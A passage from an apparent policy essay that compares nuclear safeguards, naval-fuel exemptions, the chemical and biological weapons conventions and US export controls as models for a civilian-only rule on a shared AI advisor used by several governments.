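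Acheson's committee came closer to a useful unit, time saved, in 1946, when it had to decide how much the United States could safely reveal during negotiations. It estimated that the first stage of disclosure might save as much as a year for a country that had the industry, scientists and raw materials to build a bomb within five years. Members of a shared advisor could likewise try to limit how much time an answer saves on a weapon. But the committee thought the same information would make no appreciable difference to a country working more slowly, and it seriously doubted whether any country apart from Britain and Canada could manage the five-year programme. Its figure was an expert guess about a particular kind of country, which two rival governments could not check the way they can check the weight of nuclear material.

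Rations could still be useful because they would give reviewers time to read the questions and prevent one member from taking most of the advisor's attention. But they would not make the rule civilian-only, since a member could use its whole ration on questions about weapons.

### Copies leave no gap

Accountancy can detect a theft of plutonium because the stolen material is missing from where it was stored. (Some plutonium also decays into americium, but at a known rate, so accountants can allow for it.) A reader can pass on an answer and still have it, so counting answers would not reveal the transfer, even with a better unit.

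Suppose a transport ministry starts the year with no reactor designs, receives one from the advisor, and e-mails a copy to the navy. When an inspector applies the formula at the end of the year, the opening stock is 0, receipts are 1, declared shipments are 0 and the closing stock is 1. The amount unaccounted for is 0 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, so the formula does not detect the copy sent to the navy.

Other parts of the nuclear system also assume that material is scarce. A second bomb needs another 8 kg of material, but a second submarine can be built from the same design as the first. Safeguards on nuclear material end when a state has used it up or diluted it so far that it is no longer relevant, but reading a design doesn't use it up. INFCIRC/66 also lets a government free some material from safeguards by submitting an equivalent amount of the same element, because one kilogram is as good as another.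 The government could probably not offer anything equivalent in exchange for a reactor design that its officials already understood.

The members could copy the seals and cameras used in nuclear safeguards instead of the scales. They might keep the answers in a guarded reading room, ban copies and record who came in. This would at least prevent anyone from e-mailing an answer, and it would work better for a long design than a short one. But an engineer who had understood the alloy could write down its composition from memory that evening. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) recognizes this difference between matter and knowledge. It warns that the thirst to know "cannot be 'policed' out of existence" and proposes using it to build the safeguards.

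Sometimes the members could track the materials needed to use an answer rather than the answer itself. A ship reactor needs uranium, so inspectors could let the design circulate and monitor the fuel, provided their agreement covered fuel for warships. The same approach might work for a turbine alloy if it required a rare metal from a few mines. It would be much less useful for a battery made from common materials, which is closer to the consultants' example of atomic energy from clay. The hospital software and the border negotiation would give inspectors no material to measure.

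## Submarine fuel and defence exemptions

A state may lawfully remove submarine fuel from inspectors' accounts, even though they can weigh it as easily as power-station fuel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids states without nuclear weapons from making them "or other nuclear explosive devices", but a submarine reactor is neither. The treaty requires safeguards only on "peaceful nuclear activities", which don't include running a warship. Most of what armed forces do would also be neither peaceful nor explosive, so anyone drafting a civilian-only rule has to decide how to treat it.

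Governments knew about the gap from the start. Rauf (2025), in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, says Italy and Germany were the main countries to raise the issue in the treaty negotiations of 1967 and 1968, and then helped write the exemption into INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement. The treaty's export rule has a similar gap. Article III.2, reproduced in a UN working paper, requires suppliers to insist on safeguards when they provide nuclear material "for peaceful purposes", and mentions no other purpose.

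### Paragraph 14, step by step

The exemption is in paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, which most national agreements copy as their Article 14. It works as follows:

1. The state tells the IAEA which military activity it has in mind. It must make clear that the activity breaks no promise to use this particular material only peacefully, and that nobody will make explosives from the material while safeguards are off.
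2. The state and the agency agree on an arrangement, which identifies "to the extent possible" the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. During that time the state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and of any exports.
4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful nuclear activity.

The agency has little room to object. It must agree "as promptly as possible", and its agreement covers only timing, procedure and reporting. Agreeing doesn't involve approving the military activity or learning anything classified about it. The agency has no right to know what the submarine is for, though it may know how much uranium the navy has.

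The promise in step 1 can still block a project. A state that received help from the IAEA under the older rules promised not to use it to further any military purpose, and INFCIRC/153 keeps that promise in force. Any supplier can also demand peaceful use as a condition of sale.

Paragraph 14 is less clear about when the exemption starts. Safeguards lapse only while the material is "in such an activity". Fuel in a submarine on patrol plainly qualifies, but it is unclear from the text whether uranium in the factory that makes the fuel does too. The ambiguity matters mainly to countries that make their own fuel rather than buy finished reactors.

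### Three navies and no precedent

No country has concluded one of these arrangements, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report*, but three are now trying to.

| | Australia | Brazil | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 93 per cent or more | Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or less |
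| Source | Complete reactors from the United States or Britain | Enriched and made in Brazil | Imported uranium, made into fuel in South Korea |
| Refuelling | Never | About every 7 to 10 years, or sooner | Not announced |
| First submarine | Early 2030s | 2037 or 2038 | Mid-2030s |
| Talks with the IAEA | Continuing | Open since December 2021 | First technical meeting in October 2026 |

Australia plans to buy and build eight submarines under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. In *Agenda item 11* (2026), the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission in Vienna told the IAEA's Board in June that talks on an arrangement were still going on, including on where to draw the accounting boundary around the new facilities. The embassy has also explained that, under an agreement between the three countries that took effect in January 2025, no nuclear material or equipment can move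 to Australia until the arrangement is in place.

Brazil and Argentina's shared safeguards agreement has its own version of the exemption. It is more specific than paragraph 14 because it names the propulsion of vehicles, "including submarines" (quoted in French in IAEA (2024)). Brazil's nuclear submarine project is nearly 47 years old and has not yet launched a boat. In Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026), the admiral in charge says that delivery has slipped from 2024 to 2037, while technicians assemble a prototype reactor on land. The defence ministry has since told parliament to expect 2038, according to ЦАМТО's *Бразилия откладывает спуск на воду первой АПЛ, как минимум, до 2038 года* (2026).

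Australia's fuel is more dangerous than Brazil's but harder to reach. A bomb-maker could use its weapons-grade uranium without enriching it further, but it will arrive inside a welded reactor that runs for the life of the submarine, and Australia has promised not to open it. Brazil's fuel would need much more enrichment, but Brazil has the plants to do it. In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards*, Rauf (2026) considers Brazil's home-grown enrichment the greater challenge for inspectors and asks whether a later Australian government could withdraw the country's promises.

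He suggests ways to track the fuel without learning the navy's secrets. For Australia, inspectors would measure the uranium before the supplier seals the reactor, then put their own seals on the compartment and check them in port. For Brazil, they would attend every refuelling and count the fuel elements by serial number. They would never need to know how fast, deep or quietly the submarine travels. Navies may not accept this. Brazil fears that inspections would expose sensitive details, and a South Korean official describes protecting military secrets during verification as the main difficulty.

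### China's objections

China is the most persistent critic of these plans. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026), written for the 2026 NPT review conference, argued that AUKUS violates the treaty's object and purpose and that existing safeguards cannot cover it effectively. China asked that all governments discuss the matter and decide by consensus. The conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, largely because of disputes over what to write about Iran, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

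Britain answered for the AUKUS partners at the IAEA in September. FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) points out that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval reactors, and that the treaty permits transfers of uranium at any enrichment if the transfers are not for weapons and respect safeguards obligations. Britain's reading fits the text better than China's, because paragraph 14 would have no function if every military use were forbidden. China's complaint is more persuasive as a criticism of the treaty itself.

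The two sides also disagree about who should decide. Australia and its partners want confidential talks with the IAEA's staff, after which the Director General will send the result to the Board "for appropriate action", which leaves open whether the Board must approve it. In November, China demanded that the Board and all member states decide on South Korea's safeguards as well. The United States replied that the agency already has authority to negotiate them, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. If every member had to consent, any one could block a rival's submarine, as the United States blocked Iraq's trucks.

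China's charge of double standards is harder to answer. *China Embassy Spokespersons Remarks on AUKUS Nuclear Submarine Cooperation* (2023) contrasts the tonnes of weapons-grade uranium meant for Australia with the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited Iran to 300 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent. The embassy also says that non-proliferation has never depended on countries' intentions, only on their capabilities and on effective safeguards.

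Iran has made the comparison less hypothetical by saying that it needs its enriched uranium, including the stock at 60 per cent, for nuclear-powered ships and submarines (Diario de Pernambuco, *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã*, 2026). Few Western governments will believe this, but paragraph 14 does not require the agency to believe it. The two countries can still be distinguished by their conduct. Australia has agreed to receive no fuel before it has an arrangement, while inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stock since June 2025. Conduct is a better reason to treat them differently than friendship with Washington, but the distinction then depends on each state's record, since both say the fuel is for submarines.

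The AUKUS partners say that a single model for every navy would not be effective, because the programmes differ so much (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission, Vienna, *Agenda item 5(d): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*). Tailoring the rule to each programme makes engineering sense, but it also makes it harder for a rival to predict what the rule will require of the next applicant.

### Defence outside the rule

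The European treaties go further than paragraph 14 by removing some military activities from supervision altogether. Article 84 of the Euratom treaty forbids inspectors to discriminate between materials according to their intended use. But it exempts materials meant for defence from safeguards while they are being specially processed for that purpose, and afterwards while they are in a military establishment under an operational plan. Euratom's inspectors, who check that materials go to their declared uses, have no right to check these.

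A dispute over Jason, a small reactor at the naval college in Greenwich, London, tested how far this exclusion goes. The Royal Navy had used the reactor to train people for its submarine programme. When Britain dismantled it, the European Commission asked for information about the radioactive waste. Article 37 of the treaty requires this information so that the Commission can judge the risk to neighbouring countries. Britain refused because the reactor was military. The Commission argued that the treaty's health rules applied anyway, and that Article 84 was a limited exception, which showed that the rest of the treaty covered defence.

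In April 2005, in *Commission v United Kingdom*, the European Court of Justice sided with Britain. It reasoned that a treaty meant to govern military activities would have contained general provisions to protect states' essential defence interests. Since the Euratom Treaty had none, the Court concluded that it did not cover military uses of nuclear energy. The Court added that the Community might protect the public from military radiation under other laws.

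The ruling depended on whose reactor it was and what they used it for, not on the hazard, since waste from a naval training reactor is no safer than waste from a university's. It also gives people a reason to label their work military, which is the opposite of the incentive under a civilian-only rule. If members of a shared advisor exempted defence questions from review, a ministry with something to hide would label its question a defence matter to avoid review.

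The EU's AI Act of 2024 has an exemption of the same form. The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. A system sold for both civilian and military purposes must still meet the Act's requirements. If an army uses a civilian system for defence, that use is exempt, but a defence system used for civilian purposes is covered by the Act. The same software can therefore gain or lose the exemption without any change to its code. Paragraph 14 at least requires the state to report the quantity of exempt material, whereas the AI Act's exemption doesn't require any count.

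### A peaceful bomb

Peaceful nuclear explosions posed the opposite problem, because their purpose was supposedly civilian but the device was the same as a weapon. In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use them to dig canals and release natural gas. The NPT's drafters took the idea seriously enough to promise, in Article V, that states without nuclear weapons would share any benefits at a low price. The treaty still forbade those states to make the explosives themselves, because the drafters accepted that giving a country a device for digging harbours would also give it a bomb.

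India, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a device underground in May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, and India had promised both countries to use their help only for peaceful purposes. The promise did not define "peaceful", so India could maintain that it had kept its word, while Canada disagreed and ended nuclear cooperation with India. Decades later Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, acknowledged that the device was a bomb.

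The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust the civilian label much either. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and in 1976 they set the same limit for individual peaceful explosions. A higher limit for peaceful uses such as digging canals would have let either side test a bigger weapon under a civilian label. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, bans all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones.

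The ban on nuclear explosions, even peaceful ones, is probably the clearest rule in the nuclear field, because it applies regardless of purpose. States also gave up fairly little by accepting it, since they can dig canals with excavators. Members of a shared advisor could adopt similar bans on a few subjects, such as the design of nuclear explosives, and refuse those questions to everyone. But if they refused all questions about turbine alloys or batteries, they would lose much of what they built the advisor for.

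### An icebreaker and a submarine

The ship reactor is an intermediate case between the canal bomb and the turbine alloy. Suppose a transport ministry asks the advisor for an icebreaker reactor that runs for ten years without refuelling. The request is plausible, because the Soviet Union and then Russia have run nuclear icebreakers since 1959. The advisor specifies the core, fuel, cooling system and shielding. A navy could use most of this design in a submarine, though it would still need quiet pumps, mountings that survive an explosion and a layout that fits a narrow hull.

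What the members should do depends on which of the nuclear rules they copied:

| Rule | Icebreaker | Submarine | Likely trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| No military purpose | Allowed | Refused | The navy reads the ministry's answer |
| No nuclear explosives | Allowed | Allowed | A rival's fleet improves with the members' help |
| No military purpose, but declared defence uses are exempt | Allowed | Allowed after a declaration | As above, though the members know who asked |
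| No ship reactors for anyone | Refused | Refused | The icebreaker goes without |

The exemption in the third row has one advantage over the first. A navy that can ask openly has less reason to send a civilian in its place, so the advisor's records would show the members more accurately who wanted what. But the navy would also get its answer. The NPT can exempt submarines because its drafters were trying to stop the spread of nuclear explosives, and a submarine reactor isn't one. A civilian-only rule, though, is supposed to keep members from using the advisor to gain military strength, and a fleet of submarines that can stay under water for months would add greatly to a member's strength.

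It would help if the members insisted on designs that use uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, which would keep weapons-grade fuel out of the answer and still give the icebreaker a workable reactor. However, Brazil and South Korea intend to power submarines with such fuel, so this limit would reduce the risk of a bomb but do little to prevent naval use. Reviewers could also watch for follow-up questions about reducing noise, which is important for a submarine but matters little for an icebreaker.

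Paragraph 14 makes the exemption temporary, since uranium can come back from the navy into the inspectors' accounts. That part would be harder to borrow for a reactor design, because a navy cannot give back what it has learned. The welded reactors of AUKUS are meant to let Australia run a submarine without getting at the fuel. The members could not seal a design in the same way, because it is useful only to someone who can read it.

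To track the uranium instead of the design, the members would need a new agreement, because paragraph 14 lets the fuel leave the ordinary accounts when it goes into the submarine.

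## Purpose, type and quantity in the chemical and biological weapons treaties

Nuclear inspectors can try to account for all of a country's uranium because few industries use it. Toxic chemicals are too common for that. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, which the German army released at Ypres in 1915, and factories make plastics with phosgene, which killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas. Under the chemical and biological weapons treaties, whether a substance is legal therefore depends on what it is for. Its type and amount must also fit the purpose its owner gives, which is easier to check than the purpose itself.

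### A weapon unless its purpose is permitted

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out its inspections. Article II, in the OPCW's text, defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. Every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, then counts as a chemical weapon unless two conditions hold. Its owner must intend it for a purpose that the convention doesn't prohibit, and "the types and quantities" must be consistent with that purpose. This rule is the *general purpose criterion*. The permitted purposes are:

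1. industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work
2. protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
3. military activities that don't involve chemical weapons or use toxicity as a method of warfare
4. law enforcement, including domestic riot control

Because of the third item, the convention bans much less than a civilian-only rule would. An army may fuel its missiles with a toxic liquid, because the missiles do their damage in another way. To adapt the criterion for a shared advisor, a drafter would have to delete that item. The first item would still allow "other peaceful purposes", and "peaceful" would again be undefined.

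The convention lists permitted purposes but doesn't define a "chemical weapons purpose", as OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out, so its drafters didn't have to foresee every poison. A poison that somebody invents next year will be a chemical weapon from the start unless its inventor has a permitted reason for making it, whereas the Security Council's list for Iraq covered only goods that its members had thought of. The convention's approach would suit a shared advisor, which is likely to come up with things nobody has listed. The members sharing the advisor would refuse by default, and the asker would have to name a permitted purpose that fitted the answer.

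The OPCW calls the second condition the "Principle of Consistency". For example, a laboratory that says it tests gas masks may well need a few grams of nerve agent. If it has ten tonnes, inspectors can reject its explanation without proving what the director intended.

### From intentions to tonnes

Inspectors can't visit every place that has a toxic chemical. An annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore sorts the chemicals of greatest concern into three lists, called schedules, with lighter controls on those that industry uses more.

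| List | What is on it | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Past chemical weapons and similar dangers, with little or no permitted use | A state may hold one tonne in total, only for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Significant risks that industry doesn't make in large amounts | Plants report above a threshold of between 1 kg and 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
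| Schedule 3 | Risks that industry does make in large amounts, such as phosgene | Plants report above 30 tonnes a year and may face inspection above 200 |

A chemical can be a weapon without being on any of these lists. Chlorine isn't listed, but it became a chemical weapon when Syrian government forces dropped it on towns. The lists mainly determine what governments must report and where inspectors go.

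The rules for factories also replace intentions with amounts. A plant counts as a weapons factory if, for example, it makes a chemical that could be used as a weapon and has no permitted use in that country above one tonne a year. The plant is exempt if the chemical is an unavoidable by-product of permitted work and makes up no more than 3 per cent of the output, and if the plant is open to inspection. An inspector can apply most of these rules using production records.

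The members have sometimes adjusted a threshold to suit a purpose. Saxitoxin, a poison that builds up in shellfish, is in Schedule 1, so a state must normally give 30 days' notice before sending any abroad. But laboratories need tiny samples to test seafood, so the members dropped the waiting period for medical or diagnostic shipments of up to five milligrams.

National governments collect most of the figures. In Hong Kong, for example, the bill that put the convention into effect let officials demand information from manufacturers, laboratories and medical institutions for annual declarations, according to a Hong Kong Legislative Council brief. OPCW inspectors then visit declared plants. If one state suspects another, it can request a *challenge inspection*, which starts within 12 hours of notification, according to Wasil and colleagues. The suspected state cannot refuse, but three quarters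 of the OPCW's Executive Council can vote to stop the inspection. No state requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

As with nuclear material, the checks work best on what a government has declared. Syria declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons. More than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*, a report on a January 2026 Security Council meeting. The OPCW had suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 but restored them after the government fell, and Britain welcomed the destruction of 42 munitions in August 2026 (FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*). Inspections also depend on members' payments. In November the OPCW's director-general said that members had not paid about a quarter of the year's budget and that she had asked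 all divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December (TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*, 2026).

### The same idea without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has a similar test. Article I bans germs and toxins whose types and quantities "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". But the convention has no schedules, thresholds or inspectors.

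Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to send each other annual reports on their laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks, with help from a support unit of three full-time staff. Negotiators spent years on a verification protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. Wasil and colleagues quote the American ambassador's objection that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". American officials also worried about companies' secrets. The ambassador had a point, since living things multiply and a weapons-maker can start with a tiny amount, but the rejection left the convention with no inspections.

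The members of the Biological Weapons Convention are trying again to agree on verification. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by September 2026 a working group had five negotiating days left to finish recommendations on this and six other subjects for a review conference in 2027. In one of the hardest disputes, some governments wanted easier access to biological materials and expertise for peaceful work, while others wanted to keep their right to refuse transfers. The owners of a shared advisor would probably have the same argument about its answers.

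### A hidden Soviet programme and three American projects

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built a germ weapons programme behind a civilian front. Biopreparat, founded in 1973, looked like a pharmaceutical organisation, and some of its institutes did make vaccines and medicines. Wasil and colleagues report that it employed over 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, some of it prepared for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

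Vaccine makers have to grow germs, so much of Biopreparat's staff and equipment would have suited its declared purpose. It grew more germs than that purpose required, but foreigners had no right to measure the quantities. Once the facts came out, it was easy to conclude that Biopreparat had violated the biological weapons treaty.

In the American case, people knew the facts and still disagreed about whether the work broke the treaty. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret projects. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment, to learn whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. It also planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified, to test whether the American vaccine protected against it.

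The government defended all three as protective, arguing that nobody can design a defence against a weapon without knowing how it works, and that the amounts were small. Critics pointed out that the exception in Article I for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" appears only in the part about germs and toxins, not in the part about weapons. Some State Department officials had already argued this inside the government, saying that the treaty forbade even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it.

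The treaty's text supports both sides on the bomblet. Soviet engineers had designed it for a hostile purpose, but the Americans who copied it wanted to study it. It is hard to imagine the United States accepting the same explanation from Iraq. Critics also complained that the United States had left the projects out of its annual reports. Reporting them would not have settled the legal question, but it would have made a protective purpose easier to believe.

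Members sharing an advisor would face this problem whenever one of them asked how to defend itself against a weapon, because the answer would have to explain the weapon. A rule that allowed protective questions would therefore allow some that an attacker would also want to ask, but banning protective questions would leave the members unprotected.

### A gas for the police

In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an opioid aerosol to make everyone unconscious, then stormed the building. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas and the poor medical care that followed. Russia treated the operation as law enforcement, a purpose the Chemical Weapons Convention permits. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use the gas but found that the authorities had planned the rescue badly.

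Other governments feared that a country could develop chemical weapons and call them police equipment. Switzerland officially raised the matter in 2008, as its ambassador recalled in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn* (2021). In 2021 the parties voted 85 to 10 for a decision on it, according to Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches*. Under OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), spraying people with drugs that act on the brain and spinal cord is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes".

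The decision depends on the type of chemical, so nobody had to judge Russia's motives. The OPCW's scientific advisers had found that such drugs can have a very low safety margin as an aerosol, because the drug spreads unevenly, people react to it differently, and it has to work fast. OPCW (2021) gives the example of fentanyl, which doctors consider safe under controlled conditions. Police who fill a theatre with it can't control how much each person breathes in, so it is poorly suited to rescuing some people and arresting others.

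Russia set out its objections in Russian Federation's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021):

- The decision contains no list of drugs and no definition of the category. Nearly anything that affects the body involves the central nervous system somehow, so any government could accuse another of a breach.
- "Law enforcement" has no agreed international meaning, and each state may define it for itself.
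- In a terrorist attack, only an inhaled drug can disable people quickly and reversibly.
- The change creates a new obligation, so it needs a formal amendment that each state can ratify.

After the vote, Russia's envoy told TASS that about 10,000 such substances had uses in farming, medicine and elsewhere. Supporters said the decision only clarified the existing rule and didn't affect research or medicine. According to ZEE5's *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents* (2021), the US State Department said that countries could no longer hide offensive work "under the guise" of law enforcement. In its paper nine months before the vote, Russia had raised suspicions about the United States, citing an American study from 2000 that considered 32 drugs as possible "calmatives". Russia also wrote that the United States has said since 2013 that it doesn't develop such weapons.

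The worry about medicine is weak, because the decision covers only aerosols used for law enforcement. "Reversibly" is also hard to reconcile with what happened in the theatre. The complaint about definitions is stronger. Tear gas is also an aerosol, and it differs from a forbidden drug mainly because it irritates the senses instead of acting on the brain, which leaves room for argument about new chemicals. CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings, notes that the convention's ambiguous terms are "not there by accident". The members took 13 years to interpret one of these terms, but a shared advisor would have to interpret its rule in the time it takes to answer a question.

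### Tear gas in a trench

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a riot-control agent as a chemical not listed in its schedules that quickly causes irritation or disabling effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. Police may use these agents, but Article I forbids states to use them "as a method of warfare" (Alva Myrdal Centre's copy). According to Russia, the OPCW's scientific advisers found in 2014 that only 17 of the 59 chemicals governments had declared for riot control met the definition. Russia proposed removing the other 42.

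"Method of warfare" is undefined, and the United States reads it narrowly. A 1975 presidential order lets its forces use tear gas in war for some defensive purposes that save lives, such as rescuing downed aircrew or controlling rioting prisoners. Chayes, Meselson and Smith argue in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents* for applying the whole general purpose criterion. Every riot-control agent is also a toxic chemical, because it can temporarily incapacitate people, so it is a weapon unless its purpose, type and quantity all meet the criterion. On this view, a government couldn't fill artillery shells with tear gas and call them police supplies.

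The main dispute of 2025 and 2026 is about facts more than definitions. In November 2026 Ukraine published an investigation concluding that a Russian drone dropped a grenade of CS, a common tear gas, on its troops in September 2024. Ukraine counts 14,000 similar incidents, 3,000 of which left soldiers needing medical care (Quell 2026, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*). Russia's alleged aim was to drive soldiers out of cover and shoot them. Laboratories approved by the OPCW confirmed the presence of CS, and 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop (The Straits Times, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*).

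A sample can't show whether a canister came from a police store or an army. Ukraine tried to establish that from the supply chain. It says a state arms company mass-produces the grenades and sends them to a military arsenal, which supplies units at the front (UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*). Russia's envoy replied that nobody could verify where the documents came from, and called the Telegram channel behind the evidence fake (TASS's *Russian experts could evaluate Kiev's report on chemical incidents if warranted*). Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so. Neither side has argued that tear gas is allowed in a trench, so the rule is clear on this point. Proving who broke it took two years, and Britain still wants the OPCW to determine for itself who was responsible.

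Quantity also came up in the dispute in March, when Russia claimed that Ukraine was buying more protection against chemical and biological attack than it needed (TASS's *Ukraine's chemical weapon provocations, terrorism*). The principle of consistency limits toxic chemicals, so it doesn't apply to gas masks, although Russia's claim resembles it. Ukraine also has a plausible reason to buy a lot of masks, since it says it has suffered 14,000 gas attacks.

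The quantity of a toxin in a laboratory would be very weak evidence of a plan to murder one person. Britain considers it highly likely that Russia killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024 with epibatidine, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Chemists have studied the toxin as a possible painkiller, and a laboratory could hold enough to kill one person without looking suspicious.

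### The question about a vaccine

If a health ministry asked the shared advisor which vaccine would work against a new virus, its stated purpose would satisfy Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which explicitly allows "prophylactic" work. So would the stated purpose of an institute in Biopreparat, the Soviet organization that developed biological weapons under civilian cover.

Reviewers could then look for evidence of type by comparing each part of the answer with what a vaccine needs. A vaccine-maker has to know which part of the virus the immune system should recognise and how to test the result safely. They have much less use for advice on helping the virus survive in the air, and AI developers already use filters to catch weapons questions of that kind. Information about which mutations would defeat the vaccine is the hardest part to classify, because a vaccine-maker wants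 it to keep the vaccine working and an attacker wants it to make the vaccine fail.

Reviewers can learn almost nothing about quantity from the answer itself. Ten tonnes of nerve agent are too much for testing gas masks, but a vaccine recipe is the same whether the ministry wants one dose or a hundred million. The closest equivalent to an excess quantity is unnecessary detail, and to assess that, reviewers must again judge the type of information.

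Evidence of quantity would appear once the ministry started using the answer. If a country of 50 million people ordered 50 million doses, the order would fit its stated purpose. If it secretly ordered 300,000 doses and gave them all to its army, its neighbours would want to know why, although protecting soldiers from disease is a legitimate purpose too. Inspectors could compare the country's stock of live virus with what the vaccine trials required. But they would need access to the laboratories, which the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't give them, and by then the ministry would already have the answer.

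Part of the danger was that one state had the vaccine and others did not. Checking type and quantity wouldn't reveal this, because a secret vaccine can have the same ingredients as a public one. The members could require the asker to share the answer with all of them, which would remove much of the advantage of releasing the virus. A member that refused would give the others reason to doubt its purpose. But sharing would be less useful to members without a vaccine factory, and it would show anyone planning an attack which vaccine the virus had to evade.

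## Export controls on technical knowledge

Export-control rules are the closest thing in current law to a content test, which would judge an answer about vaccines by the type of information in it. Export-control officers decide whether an engineer may e-mail a drawing abroad, or a professor may explain a machine to a foreign student, mainly by comparing the information with a list.

The American rules have produced well-documented disputes, and the government has begun to apply them to AI. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and everything else on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most other goods, software and technology and list the items that need closer control. One of the eight sample questions, "What alloy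 would let turbine blades run hotter?", shows how a reviewer would apply both.

### Is it already public?

A reviewer using Berkeley Lab's *Export Compliance Fundamental Research Decision Tree* (2020) first checks whether the technology is already published, or will be, without restriction. Later questions cover military funding and confidentiality. Under ITAR, information is public if people can get it from bookshops, public libraries, patent offices or open conferences in the United States, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints trade regulations.

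Both sets of rules also exempt *fundamental research*. ETSU's *Licenses and Exclusions*, a university guide, defines this as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, unlike proprietary research or industrial development. According to the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, ITAR limits the exemption to accredited American universities, while the EAR also allow it elsewhere.

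The policy behind the exemption dates from September 1985, when President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It keeps the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If the government needs to keep federally funded research of this kind secret, it should classify it. The rationale was that American science, and the military strength that depends on it, needs a free exchange of ideas. A National Academy of Sciences panel had reported in 1982 that the Soviet Union was acquiring a lot of American technology, but very little of it from universities and open science. On this view, secrecy would hamper American researchers more than Soviet ones.

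Textbooks already explain that nickel alloys stay strong when hot, and that single-crystal blades last longer because they have no boundaries between grains, so an answer to the turbine question at this level is exempt. A new alloy would be harder to exempt, because the exemption in BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* requires an intention to publish. The same recipe can therefore be controlled if an engine-maker invents it but not if a university does. A member of the shared advisor could promise to publish the answer it receives, then change its mind after reading it.

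### Does it help with a weapon?

If the answer isn't public, the reviewer checks whether it is ITAR *technical data*. The US government's definition (eCFR, *Technical data*) covers information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a *defence article*, meaning an item on the Munitions List. It excludes general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach.

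The Munitions List names several fighter engines, including the F-35's, and covers turbine blades specially designed for them. According to the definition that CustomsMobile reprints, even an unfinished casting is a defence article if its composition, shape or mechanical properties clearly identify it as one. A casting can therefore fall under ITAR because of its alloy, before it is machined into a blade.

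ITAR also controls *defence services*, which are closer to an advisor's work than a drawing is. eCFR's *Defense service* defines these to include helping foreigners to design, make, repair or use defence articles, and training foreign forces, which extends to "military advice". Brown University's *Defense Services* warns staff that even public information can count if they use it to train or aid a foreign military unit. A lecture on metal fatigue that is harmless in a classroom could need a licence at a foreign air base, so this part of the content test depends on who the user is.

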